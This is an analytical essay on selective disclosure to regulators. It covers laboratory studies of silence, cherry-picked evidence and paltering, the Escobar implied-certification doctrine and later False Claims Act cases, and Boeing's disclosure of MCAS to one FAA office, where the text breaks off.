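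When a design is new, the company's engineers may know about a hazard that the inspectorate has never thought of. An official who is unsure whether a valve sticks can assume that it does, but can't assume the worst about a kind of failure they have never imagined. Li and Schipper built an experiment around this distinction in *Disclosure under Unawareness*. In one version, the buyer is uncertain about one aspect of a product's quality and doesn't know that a second aspect exists.

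Even if the inspectorate knows about the hazard, it may not know whether the company has tested for it. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each quality level from 1 to 5, and only one in each pair has tested its valves. The untested companies have nothing to disclose, and their average quality is 3. If the tested companies at levels 3, 4 and 5 disclose their results, the silent group consists of the five untested companies and the tested ones at levels 1 and 2. Its average quality is 18 divided by 7, or about 2.6, so the tested companies at levels 1 and 2 do better by keeping quiet, even though the inspectorate has reasoned perfectly. Economists have studied such models since the 1980s. A rule that every company must run the test, or at least say whether it has, would prevent tested companies from passing as untested.

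Officials also cannot realistically treat every omission as a sign of bad news. A technical file leaves out thousands of things, nearly all of them irrelevant, and an inspectorate that assumed the worst about each would never approve anything.

Many regulatory decisions are also pass or fail, which can prevent the unraveling. If the pass mark in the valve example is 2.5, a company that says nothing gets the average rating of 3 and passes. The best companies then gain nothing by proving their quality, so they stay silent, and the worst companies pass along with them.

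### How readers treat silence and selected evidence

Laboratory experiments suggest that many people are too trusting even in games much simpler than a license application. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders with private information decided whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence, so senders gained by withholding bad news.

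Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared silence with something closer to the list of nine valve tests. Their 414 participants were students at Columbia and New York University. Each round used either a red or a yellow urn, with equal probability. Balls marked A made up 45 percent of the red urn and 10 percent of the yellow one. The sender saw the urn's color and the balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to a receiver. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

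When senders had one ball and could only show it or hide it, they hid it about a third of the time, more than the theory predicted. When they had 10 or 50 balls and could show one, they almost always did, because they nearly always had a good one.

An A drawn at random is strong evidence for the red urn. The correct estimate is 82 percent, which was also the receivers' average. An A the sender picked from 50 balls is almost no evidence, since even the yellow urn will produce at least one A in 50 draws more than 99 percent of the time. If every sender had shown the best ball available, the correct estimate would have been about 50 percent. Receivers realized they should be more careful, but their average estimate fell only to 64 percent.

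In the last 15 of the 30 rounds, receivers who saw nothing in the one-ball game overestimated the chance of a red urn by about 10 percentage points. Those who saw one ball chosen from 10 or 50 overestimated it by 10 to 12 points. The errors were similar in size, but selection caused more total error because it happened in nearly every round.

Jin and colleagues found that people who did not get repeated feedback were not skeptical enough. Repeated feedback did not eliminate the problem in Farina and colleagues' experiment, where receivers were still too optimistic in the second half even though everyone saw the urn's color and all the sender's balls after every round. Regulators get much less feedback than this, because an inspector seldom learns what a file left out unless something goes wrong.

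In the version where senders could show three balls out of 50, about 17 percent avoided showing misleadingly good ones when the urn was yellow, and they earned less as a result. Most senders (71 percent) behaved much as a purely self-interested sender would.

The receivers also knew how many balls the sender had, whereas regulators often don't know how many results a company has. An inspectorate reading about nine successful valve tests may not know whether the company ran nine, ten or fifty, and the same problem arises when an AI developer reports only some of its test runs. The experiment may therefore understate how much a selective submission can mislead.

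Partial disclosure can also backfire. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* considers senders who have several facts to disclose, and raises the possibility that revealing one while withholding another makes readers more suspicious. This seems most likely when the reader can see the gap. If a form has ten numbered boxes and the company fills in nine, the reader can see which one is empty and ask about it. If the company writes its own list of nine tests, the reader sees no gap and may not ask the question they would have asked if the company had disclosed nothing.

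A good reputation can also make silence safer. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal related to the sender's private information. When the signal was favorable, receivers judged silence more kindly and senders disclosed less. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal, and the loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable. A regulator might make the same mistake with a company that has a good but not perfect safety record.

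### True answers that mislead

The urn experiments do not capture how people phrase what they disclose. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied paltering (deceiving people with true statements), mostly in negotiations. They argue that it should work better than silence, because silence misleads only someone who already has the wrong idea or fails to ask, while a palter can create the wrong idea and appear to answer the question.

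One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors said she was involved only in collecting a survey of executives, and the fourth did not know. The results below do not depend on that survey.

In the most realistic experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use than for housing. The students knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and the researchers prompted them to ask whether the buyer planned commercial development. Some buyers truthfully said yes, and some lied. Others paltered, giving true but misleading answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

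| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, as rated after sellers learned the truth (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

In *Bronston*, the perjury case about Swiss bank accounts, the Supreme Court expected the questioner to notice an evasive answer and ask again. These sellers had asked a direct question, and their money depended on the answer, but few of them noticed the evasion. Before they learned the truth, they trusted the buyers who had misled them with true statements about as much as they trusted the honest buyers.

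Once they knew, they rated palterers and liars about equally dishonest. The small difference in the table was not statistically significant, but a study of 80 people could easily miss a modest difference. In an online follow-up, 155 people imagined the same kind of sale and again judged a palter about as unethical as a lie.

People who palter judge themselves less harshly than the people they mislead do. Rogers and colleagues asked 258 online participants to imagine selling or buying a used car that had twice failed to start. When the buyer asked about engine problems, the seller replied that the car drove smoothly and had started the previous week in freezing weather. Participants playing the seller rated their own ethics at 3.4 on a seven-point scale, while those playing the buyer rated the seller's at 2.5.

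The gap was wider in a live online negotiation between 98 pairs. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the people they misled rated it at 2.8. Part of the gap may be because the buyers were following instructions, which makes it easier to feel innocent. But 20 percent of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway.

In another online study, sellers could either tell the truth about a faulty car or mislead the buyer. Some could mislead only by lying and others only by paltering. Lying gave them an 80 percent chance of a bonus and paltering a 60 percent chance, yet 71 percent of those who could palter did so, compared with 55 percent of those who could lie. People seem willing to give up some money to avoid saying something false.

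Omissions are a problem for companies that rely on their employees' consciences. An engineer who would refuse to write that every valve passed may be comfortable listing only the nine that did. If the regulator finds out, the engineer will probably say the list was accurate, while the regulator will care about what the list led it to believe.

Paltering is harder to excuse when it answers a direct question. In a further study of 255 people, those who imagined paltering in reply to a question about the car's engine rated themselves less ethical (2.7) than those who imagined volunteering the same words (3.4).

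### Whether expert regulators would do better

None of these experiments tested regulators. The participants were mostly students and online workers, playing for small sums or imagining a sale, whereas a safety official has technical training, legal powers and weeks to study a file. An aviation engineer would probably spot a missing stress test that a student would overlook. The size of the errors is therefore a poor guide to how often regulators miss something.

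The direction of the errors is better supported. Farina and colleagues used a different game from Jin and colleagues and also found that people were too optimistic about what silence meant. They also cite field studies in which food companies and restaurants withheld more unfavorable information about nutrition and hygiene than the theory predicts, though those disclosures were meant for shoppers and diners rather than regulators.

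Expertise helps most when the reader knows what a complete submission would contain. It helps less with a new technology, where the company decides what to test and may be the only party that knows the full list of tests. An expert can ask for that list, and asking makes a difference. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never mentioned the fault to buyers who did not ask about it. Direct questions made sellers much more likely to admit it, though some lied.

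A regulator should probably ask "How many tests did you run, and what happened in each?" rather than "Are the valves safe?" A company that ran ten tests can answer the second question with nine true results and omit the tenth, but a truthful answer to the first has to include all ten.

### Why a company might tell only one office

Regulators also find it harder to be skeptical when another office in the same agency already has the missing fact. The officials deciding on training may assume that the company has been open with everyone, and may not know that their colleagues received a fuller account.

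*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows why a company might want to speak differently to two offices. The model has one informed sender and two receivers, who each make a separate decision. The sender can make claims privately to either receiver or publicly to both. Nobody can check the claims, and false claims carry no direct penalty, so a receiver believes them only if the sender has no reason to lie.

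Suppose valves are either reliable or liable to stick, and both offices initially think the valves are probably reliable. The licensing office decides whether the design needs a modification, and the training office decides how long the staff's course should be. The table gives invented figures for what the company gains, in millions of dollars, when an office believes the truth instead of the opposite.

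| The truth about the valves | Licensing office believes it | Training office believes it | Both believe it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Liable to stick | +1 | −4 | −3 |

The company benefits from being honest with the licensing office whether or not the valves stick. If they do stick, a modification now is cheaper than a failure later. But the company does not want the training office to know about sticking valves, because that office would require a long and expensive course. Boeing had a similar incentive to keep the FAA's decision on pilot training in place.

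If the company has to address both offices together, it compares the totals. When the valves stick, telling the truth costs it 3 million dollars, so neither office can trust its assurances. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the second audience prevents communication that would have worked with the first alone. They expect such a sender to tell the first audience the truth in private and leave the second with whatever it already believed. Here the training office would still think the valves are probably reliable and choose the short course, which is what the company wants.

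A joint meeting works better if the licensing decision matters more. If honesty with the licensing office about sticking valves were worth 6 million dollars instead of 1 million, the total would be +2 million, and the company would tell both offices the truth. It would still mislead the training office if they met in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

Two audiences can keep a sender honest when neither could alone. For example, a firm may want its lenders to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither group has much reason to believe what the firm says in private, but a public statement may be credible because any lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other.

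In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested this kind of model in the laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between the sender and the first audience.

The model leaves out much that matters to regulators, including the test data that companies submit alongside unverifiable claims and the law's power to punish misleading statements. The training office in the model is also perfectly rational, so it ignores the company's assurances and ends up uninformed but not deceived. The experiments suggest that a real office that receives nine genuine test results may well be deceived.

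If penalties are added to the example, the expected penalty for misleading the training office about sticking valves in a private meeting would have to be at least 4 million dollars to make honesty more profitable than lying. If the company had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be at least 16 million. In a joint meeting, an expected penalty of 3 million would be enough, because lying would also cost the company the 1 million it gains from being honest with the licensing office.

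## Implied certification after Universal Health Services v. Escobar

American law allows penalties heavy enough to change a company's calculations, at least when the company misleads the federal government to get paid. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after Civil War contractors had billed the government for worthless or nonexistent goods. A company that knowingly submits a "false or fraudulent" claim for federal money now owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. Reckless disregard of the truth counts as knowledge, so a plaintiff does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. Private citizens who know about a fraud can sue in the government's name as "relators" and keep up to 30 percent of the proceeds. The complaint in such a "qui tam" suit stays secret for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case.

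Under the doctrine of implied certification, a claim for government payment can misrepresent compliance with a rule it never mentions. The leading case, the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), treats such a claim as a half-truth.

### The clinic and its bills

From 2004, Yarushka Rivera received counseling at Arbour Counseling Services, a clinic in Lawrence, Massachusetts, that belonged to a subsidiary of Universal Health Services. Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for poor and disabled people, paid for it. The clinic diagnosed her with bipolar disorder and prescribed a drug. In May 2009 she reacted badly to the drug and had a seizure that put her in the hospital. In October she had another seizure and died at age 17.

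An Arbour counselor then told Yarushka's mother and stepfather, Carmen Correa and Julio Escobar, that few of the staff had licenses and that supervision was minimal. According to the couple's complaint, only one of the five people who treated Yarushka had the proper credentials. The woman who diagnosed her claimed to be a psychologist, but her doctorate came from an unaccredited internet college and the state had refused her a license. The supposed psychiatrist who prescribed the drug was a nurse who was allowed to prescribe only under a psychiatrist's supervision, which she did not have. The courts assumed all this was true to decide whether the case could go ahead, but did not find that it was.

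Massachusetts let clinics use unlicensed counselors as long as a fully qualified colleague supervised them directly and continuously. The lack of supervision therefore mattered as much as the lack of licenses.

Arbour's bills did not mention any of this. They listed payment codes for services such as individual and family therapy, and provider numbers that correspond to particular jobs. One employee who treated Yarushka had registered for a clinical social worker's number without the credentials for that job. The complaint alleged that 22 others had also obtained numbers that misrepresented their status.

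In a later opinion in the same case, *US, ex rel. Escobar, et al v. Universal Health Services, Inc*, Judge Stahl (2016) noted that the state's billing manual defined each type of therapy as therapy by a professional who met the staffing rules. Under that definition, billing an unqualified person's session as "individual therapy" looks more like a lie than a half-truth. The Supreme Court did not rely on the manual, and the state has since replaced the definition with a general statement that payment is subject to its regulations. A case about bills under the newer wording would depend more on what the billing codes imply.

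### Why the lower courts disagreed

Correa and Escobar sued in 2011, and the federal government declined to join them. The trial judge dismissed the case because, in his view, nearly all the rules Arbour had broken governed whether a clinic could take part in Medicaid, not whether Medicaid would pay for a given session.

Federal appeals courts by then disagreed on whether a claim could be fraudulent because the claimant had broken a rule the claim did not mention. The Seventh Circuit had rejected implied certification altogether in a 2015 case against Sanford-Brown, a for-profit college, holding that only an express falsehood could make a claim false or fraudulent. The Second Circuit accepted the theory, but only for rules that the government had expressly labeled conditions of payment. The D.C. Circuit had required no such label in its 2010 decision about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's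 adviser.

The First Circuit went further when it revived the suit against Universal Health in 2015. It reasoned that anyone who submits a bill implicitly claims to have met the program's requirements and to be entitled to the money. On this view, even an invoice that lists only an amount could be a misrepresentation.

### From payment codes to a half-truth

Justice Thomas's opinion for a unanimous Court resolved part of this disagreement. The Act does not define "false or fraudulent", so he gave "fraudulent" its common-law meaning. That meaning includes some half-truths, so a claim can be fraudulent even if every word of it is true.

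Everyone in the case accepted that much, but they disagreed about whether a bill makes any representation that an omission could render misleading. The relators and the federal government agreed with the First Circuit that every bill implies a right to payment. Universal Health answered that a bill makes no representations, so leaving out a violation is mere silence, and that government contractors have no special duty to disclose violations.

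Thomas did not have to choose, because Arbour's bills did more than ask for money. The codes told Medicaid that the clinic had provided particular treatments, and the provider numbers told it what kind of professional had provided them. Anyone who learned that a social worker at a Massachusetts clinic had counseled a teenager would probably conclude that the social worker was qualified for the job and had training in treating children. The Supreme Court held that a claim can be fraudulent through implied certification "at least" where it meets two conditions:

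1. It makes specific representations about the goods or services, and does not merely request payment.
2. The company has not disclosed that it broke a material legal or contractual requirement, and this omission makes those representations misleading half-truths.

One of Thomas's examples was a man who applied to teach at a college. His résumé listed his earlier jobs and then his retirement, but did not mention that he had spent the "retirement" in prison for a $12 million bank fraud.

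Universal Health also argued that a partial disclosure misleads only if it has already revealed something unfavorable. Under that argument, a seller who disclosed two planned roads would have to mention the third, but a seller who described only the view could stay quiet about all of them. Thomas rejected this in a footnote, quoting the *Restatement*'s rule that a statement containing only favorable facts can be as false as one in which every fact is untrue. That rule could also apply to a list of nine successful valve tests.

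### A bare request for payment

The Court left open whether a bill that only asks for money implies that the sender is entitled to it. Suppose the chemical company also makes relief valves and sells a hundred to the Navy under a contract that requires every valve to pass a pressure test. One valve fails its test and the company ships it anyway. If the invoice describes "100 relief valves, individually tested", the description is true but misleading because it omits the failure. If the invoice gives only a contract number and an amount due, it contains no description of the valves that the omission could make misleading.

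The second invoice is arguably misleading as well. People usually bill only for money they believe they are owed, so a reader would take the bill to imply that the company had done what it promised. But if that implication covers every rule in a contract, any undisclosed breach makes the bill a misrepresentation, and courts would have to rely on materiality and knowledge alone to separate fraud from an ordinary breach. The Court avoided this problem by deciding only the case before it.

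### Why the government's label does not decide the matter

Universal Health asked the Court to limit the doctrine to rules that the government had expressly called conditions of payment, so that companies would know in advance which violations could count as fraud. Justice Thomas found no support for that limit in the Act or the common law. He gave the example of a government order for guns that does not specify that they must shoot. A seller who knows that the government routinely cancels contracts for guns that do not shoot knows that the defect matters, even if the contract does not mention it.

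Justice Thomas also doubted that labeling rules as conditions of payment would give companies better warning. Agencies could attach the label to every rule, and companies that already face thousands of rules would not know which ones to prioritize. A label is therefore evidence that a rule matters, but a rule can matter without one, and breaking a labeled rule is not automatically fraud.

### What makes a violation material

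The Act defines a material fact as one with "a natural tendency to influence" payment or the capacity to influence it. Thomas called the standard "demanding", although the definition sounds easy to satisfy, and focused on how the government would probably react to the missing fact or had reacted in the past. He did not decide whether the materiality requirement for this part of the Act comes from the statutory definition or directly from the common law. At common law, a fact is material if a reasonable person would give it weight, or if the speaker knows or has reason to know that this particular recipient does.

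The opinion gives several kinds of evidence different weight.

| Evidence about the violated rule | Effect on materiality |
| --- | --- |
| The government labeled it a condition of payment | Relevant, but not decisive |
| The government had the legal right to refuse payment | Not enough alone |
| The company knew that the government consistently refuses to pay in ordinary cases of this violation | Can help prove materiality |
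| The government paid this claim in full with actual knowledge of the violation | Very strong evidence against |
| The government regularly pays such claims in full with actual knowledge, and has signaled no change | Strong evidence against |
| The violation was minor or insubstantial | Not material |

The federal government had proposed a much simpler test, under which a violation is material if the company knows that the government could lawfully refuse to pay. At the hearing, its lawyer had to accept that, under this test, a health contractor whose contract requires American-made staplers would commit fraud by using foreign ones without disclosing it, even if the government routinely paid contractors it knew were doing the same. The government could also make its contractors promise to obey the whole federal code, which would make every undisclosed violation of it material. The Court rejected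 this reading of the Act.

Treating past payments as evidence about materiality gives companies a reason to disclose violations. If a clinic tells Medicaid about a gap in supervision and gets paid anyway, it has strong evidence that the gap was not material, which it would not have if it had hidden the gap.

But payment is an imperfect sign of what an agency considers important. Medicaid might keep paying a clinic with serious problems because its patients have nowhere else to go, or because the clinic has promised to improve. This is probably why the Court treated payment as strong but not conclusive evidence.

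### The First Circuit reconsiders

The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether Arbour's alleged violations were material. In November 2016 the First Circuit held that the relators had adequately alleged materiality. Compliance was a condition of payment, which supported their argument. The licensing and supervision rules were central to what Medicaid was buying, and Judge Stahl wrote that the judges struggled to think of an omission more material to the decision to pay. Nothing in the complaint suggested, either, that Medicaid had paid these bills while knowing about the violations.

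Universal Health's main argument on remand was that the state had known about the violations and kept paying. Some state regulators may have heard complaints about Arbour in late 2009 and 2010, but Stahl distinguished hearing an allegation from knowing that it is true. State inspectors seem to have established the extent of the problem only in March 2012, after the relators had sued. The inspectors also worked for the public health department, not MassHealth, which paid the bills, and nothing in the complaint suggested that MassHealth knew even about the allegations.

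The court allowed the relators to continue but did not rule that Universal Health had committed fraud. It acknowledged that evidence of knowing payment might still turn up. This matters because a company usually has better access to such evidence than a grieving family does, and Stahl thought privacy rules might have kept the couple from getting records of other patients' claims.

### Are both conditions necessary?

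Lower courts soon disagreed about what the Supreme Court meant by "at least" (Jones Day, 2018). In a 2017 case against the security contractor Triple Canopy, the Fourth Circuit said that a plaintiff need not satisfy the two-part test. A 2018 Fifth Circuit decision suggested the opposite. In August 2018 the Ninth Circuit treated the test as mandatory in *Rose*, a case about an art school that allegedly paid recruiters by the number of students they enrolled, which federal student aid rules forbid.

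The Ninth Circuit judges were reluctant. The Congressional Research Service explained that two of their court's 2017 decisions had already treated both conditions as essential. One of the two had rejected a claim because the bills contained no specific representations.

A commentator in the National Law Review thought this reluctance was unwarranted because the Supreme Court had taken the case to settle whether implied certification was valid and how far it extended. It would have been odd for the Court to set out two "conditions" and not mean them as conditions.

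The Fourth Circuit's reading seems better. A rule that applies "at least" where two conditions are met may also apply where they are not, and Thomas expressly declined to decide whether every bill implies a right to payment. He would have had no reason to leave that question open if a claim without specific representations could never succeed. In practice, a plaintiff is much safer if the invoice describes what the company supplied. Many invoices do, because a government office needs to know what it is paying for.

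Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro wrote in *Escobar at Ten* (2026) that the decision "continues to baffle litigants and courts alike" and that its open questions about falsity, materiality and knowledge remain important.

### How strictly courts apply materiality

*Rose* was also controversial for its treatment of materiality. The Department of Education had penalized other schools for breaking the recruiting rule, and the majority thought this could help show that violations were material. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit in Rose Prunes the Thorns* argues that letting a mere administrative penalty prove materiality weakens the requirement, and that courts should ask whether the government would probably have refused to pay at all.

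A fine shows that an agency takes a rule seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the rule matters to payment, because an agency may fine a school to avoid cutting off the students' money. The dispute is partly about what "influence" covers. A missing fact that would have led the government to pay less, or to insist on repairs before paying, would have influenced the payment even though the government would not have refused outright.

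The Seventh Circuit took a stricter approach when it reconsidered *Sanford-Brown* in October 2016. It again ruled for the college, partly because federal agencies had examined the college several times and decided not to penalize it. The National Law Review contrasted this decision with the First Circuit's. The two outcomes can be reconciled because the Seventh Circuit had evidence of what officials did after investigating, whereas the First Circuit had only a complaint and no evidence that the paying office knew of the alleged violations.

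In *Triple Canopy*, the government alleged that the company had billed for guards at an Iraqi air base who could not pass a shooting test, and that it had falsified their scorecards. The Fourth Circuit thought the guards' inability to shoot accurately was plainly material, and treated the alleged cover-up as further evidence of materiality. People seldom forge records to hide facts they think are unimportant. This inference is weaker for an omission, because a company leaves most facts out of a submission without trying to hide them.

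### What the company believed

Under *Escobar*, a company is liable only if it knows both that it has broken a rule and that the rule is material. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court decided how the knowledge requirement applies when the rule is ambiguous.

Government drug programs often limit what they pay a pharmacy to its "usual and customary" price. The relators alleged that the retailers SuperValu and Safeway reported their higher list prices while selling many drugs to the public at a discount. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the companies, holding that what they had actually believed did not matter because a company could reasonably have read "usual and customary" to exclude the discounts.

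The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Thomas, again writing for the Court, held that knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant thought when it submitted the claim, not what a reasonable person might have thought. If the retailers believed their reported prices were wrong, they could not escape liability by pointing to a reasonable reading, found later by a lawyer, under which the prices were right. A company can also be liable if it knows there is a substantial risk that a claim is false and deliberately avoids finding out, or submits the claim anyway.

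The ruling helps relators, who can use internal emails to show that a company doubted its own claim. It also protects a company that made an honest mistake about an ambiguous rule. The Court did not decide whether a company acts recklessly if it fails to notice an obvious risk. Thomas's gun example in *Escobar* suggests that it might, since he wrote that a seller who failed to appreciate the importance of a working gun would be at least reckless.

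The history of a document therefore matters in half-truth cases. If Arbour's billing staff thought the codes implied nothing about supervision, they may have lacked the necessary knowledge. They would find it much harder to argue that the codes could be read that way if someone had warned them that Medicaid would read them as a promise of qualified care.

### Whether private citizens can bring these suits

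A separate dispute could reduce the number of cases without changing what counts as fraud. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they gave Medicare false diagnosis codes to collect more money. The defendants argued that the Constitution does not allow a private person (a relator) to enforce federal law on the government's behalf. In 2024 a federal judge agreed and dismissed the case. She held that relators are officers of the United States, whom the Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint.

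On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, reasoned that a relator, unlike an officer, does not hold a continuing position. A relator's role lasts for one case, brings at most a single payment and does not pass to a successor. Branch compared relators to a surgeon in an 1879 case who examined pension applicants for the government whenever one appeared. The Supreme Court did not consider him an officer.

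The Eleventh Circuit sent the defendants' two remaining arguments back to the trial court. One is that the president has too little control over relators to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed. The other is that the Constitution vests executive power, including the power to bring such suits, in the president alone.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that every appeals court to consider whether relators' suits are constitutional has upheld them. But three Supreme Court justices, including Thomas, have shown interest in considering the question. Several Fifth Circuit judges also want to reconsider their court's precedent, while the Sixth Circuit declined to revisit its own in January 2026. In March, the Third Circuit heard a similar challenge to a $1.64 billion award, and that case has since gone to mediation.

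Private suits are therefore lawful for now. If the Supreme Court struck them down, the Attorney General could still sue over half-truths in claims for payment. But the government would have to find the cases and choose to bring them, and it declined to join the suit against Universal Health.

### Does the doctrine turn broken contracts into fraud?

Businesses have objected to implied certification since before *Escobar*. A buyer who receives something worse than the contract promised can normally recover the loss, but under the False Claims Act the same breach can cost the seller three times as much, plus penalties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* page summarizes a brief arguing that the theory gives companies no fair notice of what could make them liable and invites abuse by "bounty-hunting relators". Akin Gump quotes a federal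 judge who read *Escobar* as rejecting "traps, zaps, and zingers" that let the government keep a substantially satisfactory product and still recover triple its price.

Thomas replied that strict enforcement of the materiality and knowledge requirements would meet these concerns. He wrote that the Act was not a means of punishing "garden-variety breaches of contract or regulatory violations". The stapler claim fails because the violation is immaterial, and a claim based on an honest misreading of an obscure rule should fail because the defendant lacked the required knowledge. Neither requirement would protect a clinic that knowingly billed for unsupervised, unqualified staff as though they were social workers.

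Escobar's materiality requirement is a good answer to the claim that every breach becomes fraud, but it does less to reduce the cost of litigation. Materiality often depends on what officials knew and how they treated similar claims, and a company may need years of litigation to prove those facts. The Supreme Court insisted that judges can dismiss weak cases early and that relators must allege specific facts, but the First Circuit's ruling shows that a complaint can survive without evidence of how the agency had treated other claims.

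Recent enforcement also strengthens the fair-notice objection. The government and relators recovered more than $6.8 billion under the Act in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act 2025 Year in Review*. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes broad efforts by the current administration to use the statute to advance its policy and political goals. A company facing triple damages may settle a doubtful case regardless of whether the alleged violation was material. That is a reason to apply the limits firmly early in a case, but not to let companies hide violations that would have changed the government's decision.

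### Money claims and safety submissions

The Act covers claims for money, and Thomas repeated an earlier warning that it is not "an all-purpose antifraud statute". The definition of a claim is fairly wide, and in *Wisconsin Bell v. Heath* (2025) the Supreme Court held that it includes requests for reimbursement under a program that subsidizes internet service for schools and libraries. But a crash report, a license application or a set of test results is not a request for government payment, so leaving something out of it does not by itself violate the Act.

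Relators have tried to connect misleading a regulator to making false claims for government payment. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Ventavia fired her the same day she reported her concerns about the trial to the FDA. Her lawsuit alleged that Pfizer's submissions to the FDA contained fabricated or manipulated data and left out serious adverse events. To sue under the False Claims Act, she had to argue that the FDA would not have authorized the vaccine if it had known about these problems, and that the government's later purchases therefore rested on fraud.

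In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, the government asked the court to end the case, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden the agencies involved. Judge Willett (2026) upheld the dismissal on November 13. The Act lets the government stop a relator's suit even after declining to join it, so the ruling did not depend on whether misleading the FDA can make a later sale fraudulent. Supporters of private suits can also cite the ruling against the complaint that the president cannot control relators.

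Even when a safety submission leads to a government purchase, a plaintiff has to show that the omission affected the decision to pay, and the government can end the suit. The chemical company's list of nine passing tests is not a claim if the company sends it only to the inspectorate. The company would come under the Act if it billed the Navy for those valves, and so would an AI developer that billed an agency for a model.

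## Boeing's disclosure of MCAS to one part of the FAA and not another

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing under 18 U.S.C. § 371, which makes it a crime to conspire to defraud the United States. Under this statute, "defraud" includes using dishonest means to obstruct an agency's lawful work, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the government lost money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2021), which set out the charge, named the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) as the part of the government Boeing had conspired to defraud.

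Boeing never stood trial, and the fullest account of what its employees told the AEG is the Statement of Facts attached to its 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice. Boeing accepted the statement as true, and much of it rests on dated emails and messages. But it was negotiated and written to support one charge, and a jury later acquitted the main employee it describes. Any judgment about who misled whom therefore depends on how far one trusts the statement.

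### A system for a rare maneuver

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX had larger engines, and their size and position under the wings tended to pitch the plane's nose up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew turn at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound). Airline pilots would not normally fly this maneuver, but the FAA could have refused to certify the plane if Boeing had not fixed the problem. Boeing therefore added MCAS, which automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

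The AEG compared the MAX with the previous version of the 737 and decided how much "differences training" pilots would need to move from one to the other. It could choose any level from A, the lightest, to E. Level B generally meant a computer course that a pilot could finish on a tablet within hours. Level D generally meant training in a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars. Pilots had to travel to one, and their airline could lose revenue while they trained.

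The AEG also published a report on each new plane. Boeing had to include the report's information about certain systems in the manuals and training materials for US airlines. The AEG therefore decided both how pilots would train and whether their manuals would mention MCAS.

Cheap pilot training helped sell the 737 MAX, and Boeing made Level B training or lower one of its design objectives. In November 2014 one of Boeing's technical pilots wrote to Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot (Employee-1 in the Statement of Facts), that "nothing can jepordize" Level B. A month later, Forkner wrote that he would be blamed for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars" if it lost Level B.

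In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing accepted a much higher estimate of its savings on simulator training, $243.6 million. Unnamed sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) said that Boeing had talked Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that later suffered the first crash, out of simulator training it wanted for its pilots.

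### What Boeing told the AEG

At a briefing in June 2015, Forkner and other Boeing employees told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. Forkner and a colleague repeated this to an AEG official afterward. This accurately described the original design.

Boeing then changed the design so that MCAS could activate at speeds as low as about Mach 0.2 if the plane registered a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The new range covered nearly every speed the plane flew at, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. According to the Statement of Facts, Boeing disclosed the expansion only to the FAA's certification staff, who decided whether the plane met airworthiness standards.

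The AEG, which did not know about the expansion, provisionally chose Level B on August 16, 2016, partly because it believed MCAS worked only in wind-up turns. Forkner told colleagues by email that day that the program's managers were "VERY happy". He also acknowledged that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". On November 10, while discussing a possible change to another flight control, he warned that telling the regulators about a new difference "would be a huge threat" to the training decision.

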